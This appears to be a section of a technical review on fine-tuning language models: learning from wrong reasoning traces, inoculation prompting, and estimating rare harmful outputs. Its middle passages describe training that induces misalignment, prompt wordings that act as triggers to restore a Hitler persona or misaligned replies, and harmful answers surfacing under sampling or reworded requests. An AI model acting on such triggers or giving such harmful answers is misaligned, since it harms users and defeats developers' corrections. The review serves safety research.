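For long reasoning, wrong examples can be useful even when they aren't marked as wrong. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They sorted the traces by whether the final answer matched the reference, then fine-tuned other models on right traces, wrong traces or both. The table shows average scores, in percent, after training on mathematics. The training did not include general reasoning tasks.

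| Model | Maths, right traces | Maths, wrong traces | General reasoning, right traces | General reasoning, wrong traces | General reasoning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

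Most of the models learned mathematics about as well from wrong traces as from right ones, and training on wrong traces led to general reasoning scores that were 12 points higher on average. Tian and colleagues think the variety of mistakes keeps a model from memorising a few solution patterns. Models trained on wrong traces also spread their probability more widely and wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

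However, many of the wrong traces may have been right, and the biggest benefit came from the dataset with the fewest real mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors in 3,660 mathematics traces and attributed 2,599 of them, or 71%, to faulty grading. Either the reference answer was incorrect or the grading program had misread a correct answer. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where faulty grading accounted for only 23% of the errors. Wrong traces then led by just two points on mathematics, the unfamiliar task, and the two largest models gained nothing from them.

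Other studies support the more modest claim that a model can learn to reason from traces with wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), 25,778 incorrect traces taught long reasoning almost as well as 22,222 correct ones, in mathematics and other subjects. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on a mathematics contest after training on all of its roughly 1,000 traces and 43.3% after training on only the 421 correct ones, but the larger dataset alone could explain the difference. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a model could learn more from another model's traces with wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people. Its explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the learner would have produced.

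A wrong final answer is also weak evidence about the rest of a trace. Thousands of tokens may be sound, and ordinary training makes all of them more likely. The mistakes probably differ from one trace to the next, while useful habits such as splitting up a problem and checking the result recur in most traces. This could explain why training on traces with wrong answers helps both when it imitates them and when it penalises them, as in Zhu and colleagues' negative-only runs. A correct answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

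Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps into correct solutions and found that errors inside a trace still do harm. The findings on wrong traces suggest that throwing away every trace with a wrong answer wastes useful text, not that the errors themselves teach anything.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on short wrong answers can also make a model give harmful replies to unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting is meant to contain such effects. During training, developers add a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, and they leave it out afterwards.

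Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn to do both. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to use capitals instead, it later replied in Spanish without capitals.

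The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model starts a reply in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.99 when prompted to. Since SFT pushes less on tokens that are already likely, the first push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.01 with it. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards them stays large.

Two further tests support this. In the first, a prompt worked only if it described the behaviour, and a similar one that just mentioned writing code had no effect. In the second, the researchers taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with "Alice", who writes in capitals.

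Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally makes a model give malicious answers on other subjects. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated those answers. But the model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not bad code. If so, a developer who wants to stop a particular error would have to name it in the prompt.

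The trait can also return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, but with the training prompt they nearly always did. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so similar wording could trigger the trait even when the instruction meant the opposite.

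The same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they reused that prompt in unrelated conversations, 21.6% of replies were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. This fits the explanation, because a model's own answers are less surprising to it. However, Qwen3-32B gained little from training on its own answers.

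### What could reconcile these results

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the mark is present when the model is in use. Enkhbayar's model wrote its warning every time, whereas Korbak and colleagues blocked the bad tag and inoculation leaves the prompt out. The rest may depend on whether training also includes examples without the mark. Standard inoculation includes none, because it puts the same prompt on every example.

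Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on responses that combined something useful with something unwanted, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples but gave the clean ones various other prompts, including one that forbade the unwanted behaviour. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training.

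Compared with standard inoculation, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six settings, and on average the models kept more of the useful behaviour. In a control experiment, the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but left the inoculation prompt on them. That helped less, so both the contrast between the prompts and the extra clean text matter.

Mistakenly putting mixed examples among the clean ones made the unwanted behaviour much more common under unrelated prompts, while mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt had little effect. When a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to put it under the inoculation prompt.

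These experiments concern style and advice, not single facts. A short wrong answer such as "Sydney" also lacks the sound reasoning that makes a long wrong trace worth imitating. Marking it could teach the model when to say "Sydney", but it would still need unmarked examples with the answer "Canberra" to correct its ordinary replies.

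## How can one tell whether an error is gone?

Training never reduces an error's probability to zero, because softmax takes the exponential of each logit and the exponential of any finite number is above zero. Lowering Sydney's logit by 13.8 relative to the other cities' logits divides its odds by about a million but still leaves them above zero. A developer can therefore only find out how rare the error has become, for which prompts, and what else changed.

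The way a system picks tokens can still prevent an output. A model that always picks the most likely token won't answer Sydney when Sydney has a probability of 0.02, and many systems sample only from the few most likely tokens. But this protection depends on the prompt, and Sydney may still be among the most likely tokens when the question is worded differently.

### Small probabilities at scale

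If an output has probability p per query, its chance of appearing at least once in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 63% after a million queries and 95% after three million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. An insult with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any reply would then turn up about 2,500 times a day. An error tied to one question is much less of a problem. If users ask for Australia's capital 1,000 times a day, a one-in-a-million wrong answer appears about once every three years.

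An average rate can also hide large differences between prompts. An error's average rate is one in a million if every prompt carries that risk, but also if one prompt in 10,000 carries a 1% risk and the rest carry none. In the second case, the error is easy to reproduce, but only with one of the affected prompts.

### What a clean sample shows

The simplest test is to ask the question many times and count the errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 samples is 5%, so 3,000 error-free answers show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) propose this kind of bound for unlearned models in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, and their version also covers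 samples with some errors. One error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1.6 in a thousand. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million error-free answers.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt and the sampling settings tested. To bound the average rate across real use, a developer can draw 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic and take one answer to each. Taking 100 answers to each of 30 prompts also gives 3,000 answers, but a wording that one user in 100 chooses has a 74% chance of not appearing among the 30 prompts.

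Many evaluations take only one answer per prompt, built from the most likely token at each step. Scholten and colleagues found that such answers made unlearning look successful when ordinary sampling could still recover most of the information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but in 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

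Another model judged the answers, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was considerably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but anyone searching for very rare errors should read the flagged answers.

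### Measuring an answer that never appears

A developer who can read the model's probabilities can check for an error without waiting for it to occur. One pass through the model gives the log-probability of any fixed answer, even one with a probability of one in a billion. But the same error can be worded in many ways, such as "Sydney", "It's Sydney" or "That would be Sydney, of course".

If one word identifies the error, one can estimate how often it appears across all the answers a model might give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to obtain reference values. One samples ordinary answers from the model and, for each answer, adds up the probabilities the model gave the word at each position, stopping if the word appears. If "Sydney" had probabilities of 1, 3 and 1 in a million at the three positions of an answer, that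 answer contributes 5 in a million. The average over many answers is an unbiased estimate of how often an answer contains "Sydney". For the rarest words tested on GPT-2 Small, which appear around one time in a billion, the standard error was under 1% of the estimate. However, the method counts "Canberra, not Sydney" as an error and misses "the city with the Opera House".

### Estimating rarer errors

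Errors that can't be identified by a single word need other methods, such as importance sampling. This method draws answers from an altered model that makes the error more often, then weights each answer containing the error by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model answers "Sydney" once in a million times and the altered model does so half the time. Each "Sydney" then has a weight of 0.000002, so 500 of them among 1,000 answers give an estimate of one in a million.

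If the altered model rarely or never produces some forms of the error, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the samples would reveal this. For example, if half of the original model's errors describe Sydney without naming it, and the altered model almost never does this, the estimate will usually be about half the true value.

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal computation. They used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and got matching estimates of how often the original model gives harmful answers. However, each plain estimate used 10,000 samples, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the true rate is one in 10,000. The comparison therefore can't show how accurate the method is for rarer outputs.

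Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, because they had reliable reference values. They trained a copy of the model to produce the unwanted output more often, with a penalty that kept the copy close to the original. They tested more than 300 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in text from GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. For comparable events, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. But the method needs a training signal that leads towards the error, which is easy to write for a single token and much harder for something like an agent deleting important data.

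Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and sample more heavily from partly written answers that seem to be heading for the error. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and its internal vectors suggest that two of them are heading for the error. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 from the other 98. The first 50 copies share the two answers' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them end in the error and none of the other 50 do, the estimated rate is 0.002. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but bad grouping makes individual estimates erratic. In their tests, the method was more efficient than plain sampling on both small and large models. It can't help with a one-token answer such as "Sydney", which has no partly written stage.

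Another line of work varies the prompt and always takes the model's most likely token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs, such as strings of English words or Python code, make a given token the top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs and limited each estimation method to about 65,000.

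The best methods tested search for inputs that trigger the token, then apply importance sampling. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) instead needs no examples of the error. It splits each hidden embedding into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines them into 4.3 billion artificial embeddings. On the four-layer model, estimates from the best search method were typically off by a factor of five and those from QLD by a factor of nine, compared with a factor of 14 for guessing the same well-chosen number for every token.

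Those figures are too favourable, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which a developer could mistake for proof that an error had gone. QLD tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new method divides the path to the error into stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one, so six stages, each with a one in ten chance, give a chance of one in a million. This method had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD still scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, which is probably the right scoring for a developer checking for a dangerous output.

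### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test set of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the worst prompt in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad that prompt will be from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. They measure each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted output and fit a line to

−log(−log p)

against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts then shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the error (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

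Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within that range, and about a third of forecasts were too low. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling full answers takes far more compute.

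The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. That assumption fails when attackers adapt their requests or when a developer tests a correction on the prompts used to train it.

### What to measure before and after

Each of these measurements can catch a failure that the others miss:

| Measurement | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Sydney" after the training prompt | The correction had no effect, or training continued long after the error had become rare |
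| The same in other wordings, in reversed questions, and after a supplied opening such as "It is certainly" | The model has lost one phrasing and kept the error |
| Log-probability of "Canberra" | The right answer fell along with the wrong one (likelihood displacement) |
| The most likely answer now | Another error, such as "Melbourne", has taken over |
| Nearby prompts for which "Sydney" is correct, such as Australia's largest city | The correction reached too far |
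| All of these again after further training on other text | The correction hid the error and later training brings it back |

Testing the model before the correction matters as much as testing it afterwards. If the model never knew Australia's largest city, we can't learn anything about the correction from a wrong answer afterwards. The tests should also use wordings that did not appear in training, since training may have fixed the error only for the wordings it used.

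When a test rewords a prompt, the worst result matters more than the typical one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Even if the other 25 wordings never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 26 would be 0.7%, thousands of times the original figure.

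Checking whether the model still gives the right answer, and what has replaced the wrong one, requires sampling as well as log-probabilities. Reading a few dozen sampled answers and grouping them by meaning shows whether a drop in the probability of "Canberra" means the model has lost the right answer or has only rephrased it as "It's Canberra". Sampling also reveals unanticipated replacements, such as gibberish and needless refusals.

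The further training in the last measurement should include questions of the same form as the corrected one, because training on them can restore a suppressed answer even if none of them contains that answer.

### Why the loss and the preference margin don't settle it

With a plain negative gradient, a falling loss reflects only the first measurement in the table. The next table compares five steps against Sydney with five against Melbourne, starting from the usual probabilities with η = 1.

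| | Five steps against Sydney | Five steps against Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.36 → −4.06 | −2.53 → −11.45 |
| Canberra's probability divided by the target's | 0.3 → 53 | 2.5 → about 540 |
| Probability of Canberra | 0.20 → 0.91 | 0.20 → 0.006 |
| Most likely answer | Sydney → Canberra | Sydney → Sydney |

The second correction has almost eliminated the right answer, yet its loss makes it look far more successful than the first. The preference margin, shown as a ratio in the second row, also favors the second correction. It ends up ten times larger because it grows whenever the probability of the wrong answer falls faster than that of the right one. Neither number measures how the model answers a reworded question or one about Australia's largest city, or how it answers after further training.

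Average reward in reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because once bad outputs are rare, removing the rest hardly changes the average. In Zhao and colleagues' small test of RePULSe, average reward was nearly the same for methods with very different rates of bad outputs.
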